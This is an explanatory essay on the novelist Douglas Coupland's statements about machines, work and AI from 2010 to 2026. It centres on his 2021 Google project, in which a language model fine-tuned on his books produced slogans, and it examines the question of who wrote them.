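# Douglas Coupland on artificial intelligence: interviews, columns and the Google slogans project

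## What Coupland said about machines, work and people before 2021

Douglas Coupland (born 1961) is a Canadian novelist, designer and visual artist who lives in Vancouver. His first novel, *Generation X: Tales for an Accelerated Culture*, was an international bestseller in 1991, and he had published twelve more by the time Penguin's short biography, *Douglas Coupland*, was written. He has written a column for the Financial Times and contributed often to the New York Times. Since 2000 he has focused more on visual art, and in 2011 he began making slogans, short statements in bold type on coloured grounds. His fullest statement on AI accompanies a set of slogans he made in 2021 with a Google language model. By then he had been making pronouncements about machines, jobs and the future of the individual for more than ten years, most of them about the internet.

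Machine learning (ML) means building software by having it learn patterns from data instead of writing every rule by hand. A language model is a machine-learning system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Language models are one kind of generative AI, which also includes systems that produce images, sound or video. ChatGPT, a well-known example of generative AI, appeared only at the end of 2022. In the 2010s, the machine learning that newspaper readers encountered mostly sorted and recommended things, such as search results or books to buy.

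### One prediction in forty-five

In *A radical pessimist's guide to the next 10 years*, Coupland (2010) published forty-five predictions in the Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, a few days before he gave the first of that year's Massey Lectures for the broadcaster CBC. The fourteenth prediction is "Something smarter than us is going to emerge". His only explanation is to thank algorithms and cloud computing (computing power rented from remote data centres).

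That is the only one of the forty-five predictions about AI. Coupland does not say what the smarter thing will be, when it will arrive, or how it will affect people. In the predictions just before and after it, he advises readers to enjoy lettuce while they can and to find someone to change their diaper. It would be a stretch to read the AI prediction as an early warning about harm to a whole society or to humanity, such as from losing control of AI systems. Futurismic's *Rejoinders to Coupland's pessimism* (2010) noted that transhumanists, who want technology to carry people past their present limits, regard the same prospect as good news, provided that someone guides it.

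Coupland does not discuss how people might steer technology. His third prediction is that the next winning technologies will arrive "no matter who invents them or where or how". He immediately adds that technology alone does not dictate the future, calls the view by its usual name, technological determinism, and treats only the pace as unknown. His last prediction is that people will accept that "we brought this upon ourselves". The two predictions can both be true if humanity as a whole causes what no single person could have prevented. Coupland does not explain how they fit together, either here or in what he said over the next few years.

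Coupland's most important prediction about work is the sixth, that the middle class is over and will not come back. His example is travel agents, who "just kind of vanished one day", and he expects the other jobs that made people middle-class to go the same way. The prediction does not involve AI. Online booking presumably displaced the travel agents, though he doesn't say so. Several other entries are clearly about the internet, including the predictions that nobody can go back to being less connected and that a person becomes a cloud of data and "just a node". Boing Boing's *Douglas Coupland's depressing next ten years* (2010) treated the whole list as an extrapolation from peak oil, financial wrongdoing and climate change, which is a fair description of most of it.

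*New terms for new sensations*, Coupland's glossary of invented terms from the same year, covers some of the same subjects. It defines "blank-collar workers" as formerly middle-class people who will never be middle-class again and will never come to terms with it. Under "pseudoalienation", Coupland wrote that technology cannot alienate people, because people created it, and only aliens could make a truly alien technology. Neither entry mentions AI, but he returned to the second idea in 2021 when talking about AI. His argument there is somewhat misleading, because people who say a technology alienates them are complaining about how it makes them live, and the fact that a human designed it is no reason to stop complaining.

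### Slogans and an asteroid

In *The Extreme Present*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco, Coupland (2016) traced the slogans to the New York artist Jenny Holzer, whose short truisms had impressed him. His rule is that a slogan should make perfect sense now but would have made no sense to someone who saw it twenty years ago. "I miss my pre-internet brain" and "Hoard anything you can't download" both meet it. The rule limits how much anyone can read into a slogan, because Coupland chooses a line for capturing the present, which it can do whether or not it ever comes true.

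Coupland's *Slogans for the 21st Century*, shown at the Vancouver Art Gallery, consists of 148 prints he made between 2011 and 2014. Their bright backgrounds echo standard coloured office paper, and the gallery hung them to surround the visitor. Two of them concern machines and work. One reads "Automated governments are inevitable", and the other reads "A fully linked world no longer needs a middle class".

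The first slogan is about automation, but its four words don't make clear whether it is also about AI. A tax office whose computers apply fixed rules is a kind of automated government, and so is a state in which machines make decisions that nobody can overrule. The slogan is close to a truism in the first sense and alarming in the second, and it can alarm a viewer without any argument to support it. The second slogan repeats the sixth prediction of 2010 and adds linking, meaning networks, as the cause.

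Coupland had to defend the word "inevitable" in Quill and Quire's *Douglas Coupland on the future* (2014), an interview about *Kitten Clone*, his book on the telecoms company Alcatel-Lucent. While researching the book in China, he met Yangqio Chen, a senior Communist Party official in Shanghai. Chen described a five-year plan to bring ultra-high-speed broadband to the richest parts of the country and a decent minimum speed to the remote ones. Coupland asked whether he had thought about the side effects. Chen replied that such broadband was humanity's fate for the next century, whatever anyone believed, and that nobody could stop it.

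Coupland compared technology to an asteroid speeding toward Earth that people refuse to believe in until it hits them. The interviewer objected that nobody controls an asteroid, but people make technology, so they should be able to decide how to use it and which aspects to keep. Coupland answered that the Chinese had decided "they might as well get there first, because it's inevitable", and called anyone who says it won't happen stupid.

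Coupland is talking about broadband here, not AI, and his answer supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. If China will build fast broadband whatever Canada does, then Canada can't keep it out of the world by refusing it. That doesn't mean Canada (or China) has no say over who gets connected first, who owns the lines, or what companies may do with the traffic, which is what the interviewer had asked about. Coupland's own anecdote is evidence against his conclusion. Chen had a plan with priorities and a minimum speed, so a government was deciding in some detail what form the technology would take.

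The asteroid image is also misleading because an asteroid arrives at the same time whatever people believe. If each country builds because it expects the others to build, that expectation helps cause the race, and officials who tell visitors that nobody can stop it help make it hard to stop. It is still reasonable to make the narrower claim that a country that refuses alone will probably end up living with the technology anyway.

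Later in the interview, Coupland discussed 3D printing and the thousands of middle-class workers it might make redundant. He was optimistic about human obsolescence, the idea that technology leaves people, their work or their individuality without a function. "History is this endless chain of people being made irrelevant," he told Quill and Quire, adding that they then find new ways to be relevant. He thought that people had gained more than they had lost. This is hard to reconcile with his 2010 remarks about travel agents, whose jobs he said would never return. He doesn't explain the difference. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant that a society finds new work while the particular people who lost the old work do not. The second reading would make both statements true, but his optimism much less comforting.

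### "Artificial Intuition"

Coupland's most direct treatment of AI from these years is *We are data*, a long essay that the Financial Times published in July 2015. One of his subjects is Google's power, and he was artist in residence at the Google Cultural Institute in Paris at the time.

In the Financial Times essay, Coupland introduces AI through a joke about an invented app called Wonkr, which puts pollsters out of work. It quizzes its users about politics and, once enough of them are in one place, reports the mix. A restaurant in Nashville, for example, is 73 per cent Republican, while its kitchen is 84 per cent Democrat. He then adds Believr, for religion, and Hungr, for the appetite for power. Cross-referencing both with what people already give Tinder and Grindr, he says, makes the behaviour of individuals and crowds easy to predict. Coupland calls what makes this possible Artificial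 Intuition, which he sums up as data plus machine intelligence. It happens, he writes, when a computer analyses data in a way that "mimics human intuition at the deepest levels", among which he counts language and even religious thinking.

Coupland is describing machine learning under another name, and he makes the important point that its power comes from the mass of data as much as from the software. He is wrong about how it works, though, when he writes that its designers set out to replicate human neural networks. Artificial neural networks take their name and a loose idea from the brain, but they are layers of arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers in them until the outputs fit the data.

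The AI in the essay recognises, sorts and nudges people. It would have matched the Unabomber's manifesto to Ted Kaczynski's writing style in under a tenth of a second, whereas in the 1990s it took Kaczynski's brother to recognise it. It notices that a passenger is tall and offers extra legroom for $29. In the most extreme example, it builds a synthetic double of a person, which then tries to sell that person a polo shirt. No machine in the essay writes a novel or escapes human control. Coupland casts the organisations that want the data as the villains. He calls the coming "Golden Age of Intuition" dreadful because he expects sales pressure that is boring, finely targeted and constant. He doesn't commit to a view on whether the technology itself is frightening, writing "maybe it is (or maybe it isn't)".

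He also connects AI with jobs here, more clearly than anywhere else in this period. He writes that machine intelligence will become "profoundly more intelligent" while society watches one category of labour after another disappear. But the rule he offers, Doug's Law, is about apps. He says an app succeeds only if it puts a lot of people out of work. Tinder and Grindr, the two successful apps he starts from, are poor examples because it is hard to identify anyone who lost a job to them.

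Near the end he returns to inevitability, writing that "the same end state will be achieved regardless of human will". He is discussing the internet and its attendant technologies, of which AI is only one. But he has already undercut this claim. Discussing Google's hold on search in Europe, he writes that the time to fix the problem was twenty years earlier, and that China, with its own search engine and social networks, was "the only country that got it right". (He did not envy the result, and found the idea of a government-run search engine in Britain or Spain scarier than a private one.) So human will did matter in the 1990s, in at least one country. His claim is then really about lateness, and in places he says as much, writing that it "may simply be far too late in the game". This is a better claim than the asteroid because it can be debated case by case. It also leaves a society that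 acts early on the next technology some chance of shaping it, though Coupland doesn't draw that conclusion.

The boldest wording of the period is the title of a forty-page booklet from the Rotterdam publisher V2_, *Machines Will Make Better Choices Than Humans* (Coupland, 2016). As a title, it deserves about as much weight as a slogan. The publisher describes the three essays inside more mildly, saying that technological advances "are shaping us as much as we are shaping them", which is closer to the Quill and Quire interviewer's position than to the asteroid.

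*Bit Rot*, a collection of more than 65 of his stories and essays, came out in the same year. The title refers to how digital files decompose, and Kirkus Reviews quotes Coupland as saying that it also describes how his brain has felt since 2000. The National listed the subjects of the book and its accompanying exhibition as globalisation, pop culture, the internet and social media, but not AI. In the San Francisco talk that November, he wondered whether constant acceleration might bring humanity to a "collective cracking point". This was about as close as he came in these years to speaking of harm on that scale, and here too his worry was the pace of change in general.

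### Berlin, and the end of the office

In early 2017 Coupland was a star speaker at an event in Berlin on the future of work, hosted by the office equipment company Konica Minolta. In an interview backstage, Coupland, who had not had a job since 1988, said, "The nine to five is barbaric." He predicted that people would one day see it much as they now see nineteenth-century child labour. He also said that the idea of the job for life had disintegrated and that no one now expected it. Wringham, in *Coupland*, passed on the remark about the nine to five with delight to readers of New Escapologist, a magazine for people who want to avoid having jobs.

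Coupland told the audience that cloud-based technology and ever-faster downloads were making the office obsolete, and that work would be spread through the day between leisure and home life. He said Facebook was already encouraging its staff to work from home on Wednesdays, and that in future every day would be a Wednesday. He thought this would be hard on people who crave structure, but he saw no reason to mourn the old routine.

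None of that is about AI. *What's in store for Generation Z?* (Vickers, 2017) presents the talk as a forecast of what work would look like "with the advent of artificial intelligence", but those words are the reporter's. Coupland's quotations in the article are about the cloud, privacy and a next massive technology that is already on its way, though "we just don't know what it is". He does use the term in *The future is already here* (Reid), an undated interview for a schools magazine in which he gives several of the same answers. His remark there that "AI is already in everyday life" is closer to a pun than to a comment on machine learning, because his reason is that people sit in front of screens all day, so their experiences are artificial.

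In his Berlin talk, Coupland predicted a world with more people and fewer things for them to do, in which "keeping people occupied is the new full-time work". He said that doing nothing is delightful but having nothing to do is horrific. The winners would be people with an actual skill. This prediction doesn't depend on any particular technology. AI could bring about such a world at least as easily as fast downloads could, though Coupland didn't say it would.

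### The missing white-collar jobs

Recent American figures allow a rough check on Coupland's most frequent prediction, that middle-class work would vanish. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported on a November 2026 study by two American research groups, RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with about 33.4 million if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by some 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the researchers, the missing workers were never hired, rather than let go. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. The researchers suspect AI but caution that it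 may not explain the whole gap, since interest rates rose and companies had hired heavily during the pandemic.

Newer data point the other way. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported that job openings rose by 214,000 in October, with large gains in finance and insurance (162,000) and in professional and business services (108,000), fields that seem especially exposed to AI. However, the hiring rate was unchanged at 3.4 per cent.

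Coupland deserves some credit for predicting the direction of change, but he overstated its size. A shortfall of 1.5 million jobs is about 4.5 per cent of the number the trend implied, which is bad for new graduates but far from the end of the middle class. His timing was also off. His guide covered the ten years from 2010, and for most of that decade white-collar employment was on the rising path that the study uses as its baseline. He named connectivity as the cause, not AI, both in the slogan about a fully linked world and in Berlin. He mentioned machine intelligence alongside the disappearing jobs only in the 2015 essay, and even there the law he named after himself was about apps.

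## Slogans for the Class of 2030: how it was made and who wrote it

On 29 June 2021 Google published *Slogans for the Class of 2030*, twenty-five slogans that Coupland drew from the output of a language model. He meant them for people then in their early teens, who would leave university in 2030. He had already made several works with Google's engineers during his Paris residency in 2015 and 2016, including a book called *Search* and a sculpture called *The Living Internet* (Henry, *Douglas Coupland fuses AI and art to inspire students*, 2021). Coupland told Heman Chong of ArtReview Asia (2016) that the book derives from all the English-language Google searches of February 2015. An excerpt from it appeared in *Bit Rot*, and Kirkus Reviews thought it fell flat. *Search* was a book of strangers' words with Coupland's name on it, so the question of who wrote the slogans was not entirely new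 to him.

### From a million words to twenty-five slogans

Google approached Coupland. In his artist's statement in Google Arts & Culture's *Slogans for the Class of 2030 by Douglas Coupland*, he attributes this to a creative life that is "half visual and half verbal". Nick Frosst, a Google researcher, received all of Coupland's written work from the previous thirty years. *Google and Douglas Coupland Meet at the Intersection of AI and Creativity* (2021), by Cossette, the project's advertising agency, lists thirteen novels, two story collections, seven non-fiction works and some writing for film and television. Together they came to more than a million words.

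Frosst used these texts to fine-tune a language model, which MediaPost's *Google* describes as a neural network that predicted the next word. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts so that its output takes on their style or subject. A million words is far too few to teach a model English from scratch, so it helps to start with one that has already learned it from other people's writing.

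A program then goes through the new texts word by word. At each point, the model gives a probability to every word that might come next, and the program slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the word Coupland wrote more likely. The model uses the same numbers for every sentence, so these changes also affect sentences he never wrote.

The next step was to add social media posts by members of the public. Henry, who works in marketing at Google Canada, says the model learned from these posts to produce short, topical statements. This matters because a slogan has to stop rather than lead on to another sentence, as a sentence in a novel does. The table follows one of the finished slogans, "I Like To Think Of My Soul As A Machine", through both rounds of tuning, starting after the model has produced everything except the last word. All the numbers in the table are invented.

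| | Before tuning | After Coupland's books | After the posts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that "machine" comes next | 2% | 12% | 10% |
| Chance that the text then stops | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of both | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the third. In this example, the books make "machine" six times as likely, and the posts make the model six times as likely to stop there. Together, they raise the chance of the slogan's ending from one in 500 attempts to about one in 17. A program typically picks each word by a weighted random draw, so the same opening can produce different text each time, and somebody has to read a lot of it to find the good lines.

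Coupland combed through the model's output, which he called "data dumps", and found characters from one of his novels talking to characters from another. This could happen because the model had learned from all the novels together, and nothing in its training required it to keep their characters separate.

The accounts disagree about whether Coupland chose the posts. Google Arts & Culture says he selected the posts themselves. Coupland (2021), in *Slogans for the Class of 2030*, says he selected only their topics, as does the notice on his website, *Slogans for the class of 2030* (2021). If he chose only the topics, somebody else or a search program chose the posts. Google's accounts don't mention whether anyone asked permission from the strangers who wrote them.

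Google did not publish the model's name, how much text it produced or any of the raw text. Coupland has not said how much he edited the lines. The slogans are dated 2020, but according to Canadian Business, Frosst had joined the start-up Cohere by January of that year. If he tuned the model while still at Google, it probably dates from 2019 or earlier, about three years before ChatGPT. Language models of that time often repeated themselves. "A Person Has To Be Unique To Be Unique" and "We Want To Reinvent Ourselves We Want To Be Ourselves" both look like examples of this, although a human writer could have repeated the words on purpose.

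### What went into one slogan

No one can divide the credit for "I Like To Think Of My Soul As A Machine" exactly. The frame, "I like to think of my something as a something", is a stock English pattern that the model very likely learned before it was given any of Coupland's writing. The posts probably account for the brevity and perhaps for the confiding tone, since people write that way about themselves online.

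The pairing of soul and machine sounds more like Coupland. In the ArtReview Asia interview he described "the great divide of the twenty-first century", in which religion offers an afterlife while modernity offers only a future. A slogan that treats the soul as a piece of equipment brings together the two sides of that divide. But "soul" is also a common word on social media, and Coupland chose the lines, so he would naturally have kept those that sounded like him, wherever they came from.

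How much Coupland contributed by selecting the slogans depends on how many lines the model produced. If he kept one line in ten, the slogans are mostly the model's work, but if he kept one in ten thousand, they owe a great deal to his taste. The missing figure for the volume of output therefore matters more than the missing name of the model.

Coupland also gave the line its setting. The bold type and coloured background come from his earlier slogans, and he says in the statement that his visual work has "a look and an aura unique to me", though he had help here too, as Cossette's credits name a slogan animator and an illustrator. The context matters more than the design. The "I" could be anybody on a blank page, but in a project about machine learning it could be Coupland, a graduate of 2030 or the software, and the last possibility makes the line funny. That effect comes from the decision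 to show the ten words there, which is the best argument for calling the work Coupland's even if he didn't change a letter.

### "Did I write them? Yes. No."

Google's account gives Coupland the largest role. Henry says the system supplied "suggestions of text for Coupland to use as inspiration", and Cossette refers to "suggested language". In this version, Coupland read the output and then wrote the slogans himself. Coupland is more modest, saying that "from these outputs" the statements "appeared like gems", which sounds as if he found the sentences and perhaps polished them.

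Toronto Guardian's *Google x Douglas Coupland* gives a third version, in which the words were "all originally written by Coupland" and the algorithm recombined them. That can't be right, because the same article describes the addition of posts by the general public. This version also misdescribes the technology, though Coupland's talk of a million words "reprocessed and reassembled" makes the mistake understandable. A language model can repeat passages it learned from, but it can also produce a line that appears nowhere in his books, made of words that every English speaker uses.

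Coupland's is the easier to believe of the other two versions. He did the combing, and "inspiration" is a convenient word for a company that wants to present AI as a helper. He doesn't even like the word. In Abraham's *Douglas Coupland on His Influences and Pre-Internet Brain*, an interview about the slogans he writes without a machine, he was asked about inspiration and replied that the word "doesn't feel applicable here". He said those slogans start from thinking about a particular situation, such as ecology, robotics or the prospect of Greece leaving the euro.

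The slogans also suggest that Coupland chose more of them than he wrote. His rule, which he repeated to Abraham, is that a slogan should have made no sense to anyone twenty years earlier. "In The Future We Will All Be The 1%" more or less passes, since "the 1%" only became a popular name for the rich around 2011. But most of the series fails. "Time Is A Beautiful Thing" and "Life Is A Metaphor For Our Souls", for example, would have made as much sense in 2000 as they do now. Coupland may have relaxed the rule for a teenage audience, but a simpler explanation is that he was choosing from lines that a model had produced without it.

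Coupland's own answer on authorship is "Did I write them? Yes. No." On whether the slogans could have existed without him, he says "No." That is true in one sense, but being necessary to a work doesn't make someone its author. His typesetters were necessary to his novels, and nobody credits them with writing *Generation X*. If his million words were necessary to the slogans, so were the strangers' posts, Frosst's tuning and all the writing from which the model first learned English. The slogans would then have thousands of authors, most of whom don't know they contributed.

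The claim is also doubtful if it is about the sentences alone. Somebody had surely written "Time is a beautiful thing" before 2020. But the series could not have existed without Coupland, since it consists of lines he chose, presented in this format under his name. That is a good reason to call him the author of the artwork, just as a photographer is the author of a picture of a street somebody else built, but a weak reason to call him the writer of its sentences. "Yes. No.", which Coupland leaves unexplained, is therefore a fair answer if the "Yes" is about the artwork and the "No" is about the wording.

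MediaPost reports that Coupland also called AI just another tool, like pencils or paintbrushes. That doesn't fit his other remarks. If the model were like a pencil, the answer to "Did I write them?" would be yes. He also said that reading the output introduced him to a "parallel universe Doug", which isn't how people usually describe using a tool.

### Scissors and probabilities

Coupland writes in the statement that the process was "in some ways" no different from how the Futurists recombined text in the 1920s, or from the cut-and-paste methods of the American novelist William Burroughs in the 1950s and 1960s. He also cites the Surrealists, who believed that putting everyday things side by side could reveal buried emotional truths.

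Coupland is right about the general resemblance, but his history is a little loose. The best-known method of this kind from the 1920s came from Tristan Tzara, a Dadaist, who proposed cutting the words out of a newspaper article, shaking them in a bag and copying them down in the order they came out. Burroughs learned the cut-up from his friend, the painter Brion Gysin. In all these methods, the artist lets a procedure determine some of the wording and then decides what to do with the result. Anyone who accepts a cut-up as Burroughs's work has no obvious reason to reject the slogans as Coupland's just because he used a procedure.

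The two procedures are nearly opposites, though. Burroughs wanted surprise, and cutting across grammar and sense with scissors meant that no reader could predict the next scrap. A language model chooses each word according to how likely it is to follow the words before it. It can still produce odd sentences, particularly when the program draws unlikely words, but its training pushes it towards predictable ones.

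Coupland noticed the effect. He says that in his case, "instead of creating jarring unexpected clashes", the system let him speak with himself in "an odd and dreamlike manner". Next-word prediction would avoid such clashes whoever's books were used. But because it favours likely words in a likely order, it also produces predictable sentences, which may be why so many of the slogans sound like greetings cards.

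The idea that Coupland was speaking with himself needs more caution. The model had learned his habits, but it had also learned from strangers' writing and whatever text it was trained on first, so some of the voice was theirs. His sense of recognition is also weak evidence, since he was looking for lines that struck him and could ignore the rest. By his account, the model produced the lines and he read and chose among them, which is more like going through old diaries that somebody has rewritten than having a conversation. The exercise may still have been useful to him, because a writer with thirty years of work behind him can't easily see his own habits, and a machine that exaggerates them might help him notice some.

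Later research makes his sense of recognition more plausible. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on an author's complete works made expert readers more likely to prefer its text. In one comparison, three readers with graduate training in writing judged two imitations of the novelist Junot Díaz, one by a human writer with the same kind of training and one by a fine-tuned model. All three found the model's version closer to Díaz's style. One thought the human's version was too restrained and formal, with less of a personal voice. Those models were much newer than Frosst's, so the result shows what the method can do but is little evidence of how well Frosst's fine-tuning worked.

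Coupland gave Google his books willingly, whereas other authors have sued AI companies for training on theirs without permission. Those authors have more reason to worry now, since *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found that experts preferred human writing to AI writing, but that this preference reversed when the AI was fine-tuned on high-quality books.

### The Doug App

Near the end of the statement, Coupland asks whether it will be possible to create "a new Doug App, so to speak". He answers "Possibly," but wonders why anyone would want his app when they could become their own.

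Coupland had been playing with the idea for years. In a lecture that Maisonneuve (2014) covered, he imagined an app named Todd that monitors its owner's emails, memos and documents, learns the words the owner tends to use, and becomes a digital double. *Bit Rot* then included a piece called "An App Called Yoo". Kirkus Reviews took it for an inelegant satire, but Coupland told Chong that Yoo had begun as a project to design an app as art, "unironic and for real". He dropped the project when he learned more about how search works and decided the app would have to cover too many parts of the internet to be practical.

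Frosst's model was a modest version of Todd, tuned on published books instead of private emails. It can produce a paragraph in Coupland's manner, but it has no access to what he never put on paper and no stake in what happens to him. Most people haven't published a million words, so to become their own app they would have to hand over their messages, as Todd's owner does. Coupland's cheerful invitation doesn't mention this, although the data double in his 2015 essay, which tried to sell a polo shirt to the person it copied, shows that he knew about it.

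He took the idea further in *Douglas Coupland on Generation X at 30* (2021), a Guardian essay in which he says that he has turned into an app and asks whether individuality will become obsolete. He exaggerates about the app, since it was a text generator whose output he still had to sift by hand. The loss of individuality is a form of human obsolescence, but he had arrived at that idea mostly by thinking about the internet.

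From September 2019 to January 2020, Coupland, the writer Shumon Basar and the curator Hans Ulrich Obrist presented their exhibition *Age of You* in Toronto. MOCA Toronto's *Age of You* (2019) describes online behaviour as the century's most valuable resource, says that a large part of each person is "extracted", and asks whether individuality is "morphing into something else". A few of the works used AI or machine vision. The exhibition previewed their book *The Extreme Self*, which came out in 2021. The book is mainly about the smartphone and social media, and Chaves (2021) found that it only skims the surface of AI. Coupland told Chaves that the extreme self is, loosely, "that weird new thing we've all become inside our heads". The book says that anyone over 40 remembers classic individuality, and that "now it's almost a handicap".

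A handicap is not necessarily obsolete. Coupland's remark to Abraham that being an individual is "more work than ever" is a separate claim, because people can find something exhausting and still need it. He worried that people hand that work over to any crackpot cause that will give them an identity, which can happen without AI, and he gave opposition to vaccines as an example.

The Doug App offers evidence on both sides of the question. Tuning a model on Coupland's million words is worthwhile only if they differ from everyone else's, since otherwise an untuned model would do just as well. The app therefore depends on his individuality. But once it exists, a reader who only wants some text in Coupland's style no longer has to wait for him to write it. His individuality would still be useful as raw material, but he might be less needed as a writer. This worry is narrower and more practical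 than the end of the individual, and closer to what writers now fear.

Coupland was not consistent about whether he was forecasting any of this. "Prediction is a charged word and I reject it," he told Bertolino and Cafolla (2021) in *This novel asks how humans can weather this era of extreme change*. The interview appeared the day before the slogans, whose accompanying statement declares that "in the future we will all be speaking with ourselves". He presents this as good news. Yet when Obrist asked him in *Me. You. Us. Them* (Coupland, Obrist and Basar, 2020) what would change most about individuality by 2030, he said it would be people's inability "to handle or exist inside the physical world". His model was the hikikomori, Japanese recluses who may leave home only at night to buy snacks. A person who stays indoors talking to a copy of himself would fulfil both forecasts, and Coupland did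 not say how the class of 2030 could speak with themselves without also withdrawing from the physical world.

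## Fear of AI and his later comments, 2021 to 2026

In the statement that accompanies the slogans, Coupland also addresses people who are afraid of AI. He says it attracts "an unusual amount of paranoia", and that the same people would probably be fascinated if they looked more closely. "It's not 1984. It's not a zombie apocalypse," he writes in Google Arts & Culture's presentation of the series. In his view, AI finds signals in what seems like noise, and it isn't an alien intelligence, "just new ways of looking at ourselves".

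### One text generator, or AI in general

This is a fair description of the model that Nick Frosst tuned for him. The model could only produce text, and Coupland chose the lines that the public would see, so it could do little harm. But the passage is about "AI (or ML)" in general, and he mentions his own project only at the end, as an example. One harmless program is weak evidence about a whole technology, especially one that can now do more than produce text.

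In the Maclean's interview *Can AI Do Good?* (2026), Frosst says developers have made models good at predicting the next line of code or the next action to take, as well as the next word. A program now reads what the model predicts and, if it is a command, carries it out. The program then adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model predicts another command. This repeats until the task is done. Systems that work this way are called agents.

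Frosst gives the example of asking an agent to find and summarise a document that somebody sent him on Slack, an office messaging service. He also mentions a health-care application with about 1.5 million patients, who can now book appointments through a chatbot instead of calling a person. His point is that these jobs are dull. But a bad prediction can now cause a missed appointment, whereas Coupland could just throw away an odd sentence. An agent also saves little time if somebody has to read every output first, as Coupland did.

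"It's not 1984" is the weakest part of the passage, because a surveillance state wants to locate signals in noise. Coupland knew this. The computer in his 2015 essay that identifies the Unabomber by his prose could help in a murder case, but it could also expose the author of an anonymous pamphlet. The concern is no longer hypothetical. Maclean's mentions in the same interview that the US Department of War temporarily blacklisted the AI company Anthropic after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

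### The client was Google Canada

Coupland's remarks on paranoia were both an artist's statement and advertising copy. Cossette, the agency behind the campaign, lists Google Canada as its client. Peter Ignazi, the agency's global chief creative officer, says that AI can be a little intimidating and that "this entire thing" was meant to make it less so. Google Canada also had recruitment in mind. In Strategy's *Google spark talk about A.I. with Douglas Coupland*, a trade report on the campaign, Chris Henry of Google says the company wanted to reach students considering a career in the arts and "encourage more students to move into that space".

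The team had first planned an exhibition in Toronto, but when the pandemic closed the museums, it put the slogans on digital billboards in Calgary, Vancouver and Toronto. A video about the project took over Google Canada's homepage for twenty-four hours. Cossette also reprinted the passage on paranoia with few changes, one of which was to cut the opening words, "My thinking is that", so an opinion now reads like a statement of fact.

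Coupland has drawn a firm line between art and work like the Google slogans. When Abraham asked him in 2021 what distinguishes advertising from art, he answered, "With art you're not selling anything." Later that year, in the Maclean's article *Douglas Coupland on his new book, 'Binge'*, he said that art is what you do in your studio only because you want to, whereas a commission is design. Google approached him, and it was selling a friendlier idea of AI. By both of his tests, the Class of 2030 slogans are closer to design or advertising than to art, despite the title of the statement.

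That doesn't mean he was insincere. The accounts by Google, Cossette and Strategy don't mention a fee, and even while he was artist in residence at Google's Paris institute, he wrote that a dreadful age of data-driven selling was on its way. The sponsorship does explain why his reassuring opinion had an advertising agency behind it, since a company that wants to make AI less intimidating has no reason to promote his warning. Coupland could have meant both, but the public would still have heard much more of the reassuring opinion.

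### The usual apocalyptic suspects

An essay Coupland wrote for the opinion website UnHerd is better evidence of what he thought, because UnHerd had no AI to promote. It was published on 11 July 2021, twelve days after Google launched the slogans. In it, Coupland (2021) describes a long fascination with the end of the world. For a high school art class, he made dioramas of gas stations straddling the San Andreas fault, combining two ways the world might end, the oil crisis and an earthquake. He suspects that he was jealous of a future he would never see, and he now finds the whole idea corny.

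The essay mentions AI twice, both times in a list. The first is a list of film plots in which capitalism, AI, viruses or the environment "runs amuck". The second is "our list of the usual apocalyptic suspects: viruses, radiation, famine, climate, AI and comets". Coupland calls these known unknowns and says the real apocalypse will be an "unknown unknown" that arrives quickly and unexpectedly. As an example, he imagines a fatal interaction between a brand of Covid vaccine and a brand of toothpaste, though he admits he is being facetious.

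This only just counts as a comment on larger AI risk, meaning harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, because he mentions AI in one word and doesn't say how it might cause a catastrophe or how likely that is. But the list is hard to reconcile with the artist's statement. Viruses and comets are real dangers, and virologists aren't considered paranoid for studying viruses. If AI is a similar danger, some of the people who worry about it may also just be doing their jobs.

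A danger is no less likely because it is on a familiar list. Coupland was writing during a pandemic caused by the first danger on his own list. A stronger version of his argument would be that people guard against the dangers they know about, so the one that harms them is one nobody was watching for. He may have meant something like this. But that argument works only if people keep watching for the known dangers, including AI.

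He then says that his biggest issue with the end of the world is that "I no longer believe in it", because he has seen people fix acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. He expects them to fix global warming too. These are good examples, but they support a different lesson from the one about paranoia. Scientists raised the alarm, and governments then limited sulphur emissions and agreed by treaty to phase out the chemicals that were destroying ozone. Those chemicals were a very useful technology, so the treaty also counts against his earlier comparison of technology to an asteroid that nobody can stop. Coupland doesn't say whether governments should treat AI the same way.

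Two days after Coupland wrote that "we'll be fine", the town of Lytton, three hours' drive from Vancouver, reached 49.5°C, the highest temperature ever recorded in Canada. A wildfire then burned it to the ground. He added the fire to the essay, kept the optimistic sentence, and ended by promising that all of this will get fixed. It was honest of him to print both. But optimism that persists after a town burns down is closer to a temperament than to an estimate of risk, and it would be a mistake to infer a probability for AI from it.

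Coupland's UnHerd essay also returns to his old theme that technology comes from people. In 2010 he had argued that technology can't alienate people because they made it, and his slogans statement offers much the same thought about AI as a comfort. In the essay, the human origin of the disaster is the problem. He dislikes films in which aliens destroy the earth because they blame outsiders for something that human beings will do themselves. "Human beings have earned the right to end the world," he writes. He is half joking, but if people are at all likely to end the world, it isn't reassuring that AI comes from them.

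### The *Binge* interviews

Coupland's next book, *Binge*, a collection of sixty very short stories, came out later in 2021. The Maclean's profile describes him as a pessimist who has kept his hope "in the face of burgeoning AI and deteriorating climate", but that phrase is the journalist's. Coupland's closing remark in the profile, "Things will be just fine", is about the "data stain" rather than AI. The data stain is the trail of searches and camera footage that people can't erase. He thinks it will leave them with virtual selves they may neither like nor recognise, but that they will stop caring how others see them.

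This prediction about embarrassment is plausible enough, but it wouldn't help someone whose insurer or government had seen the same trail.

In the profile he says the whole book is about "getting to see everybody's search history". In one story, for example, a man looks at what his mother has been searching for and wishes he hadn't. Babiak (2022), in *Snippets of a consumer society*, read the collection as a portrait of consumer culture and noted how many of its characters are grown-up children who never leave their rooms. Coupland had forecast this kind of withdrawal for 2030. One of these recluses became a millionaire by spotting a statistical flaw in a lottery, so at least in the fiction a person can withdraw from the physical world without becoming useless.

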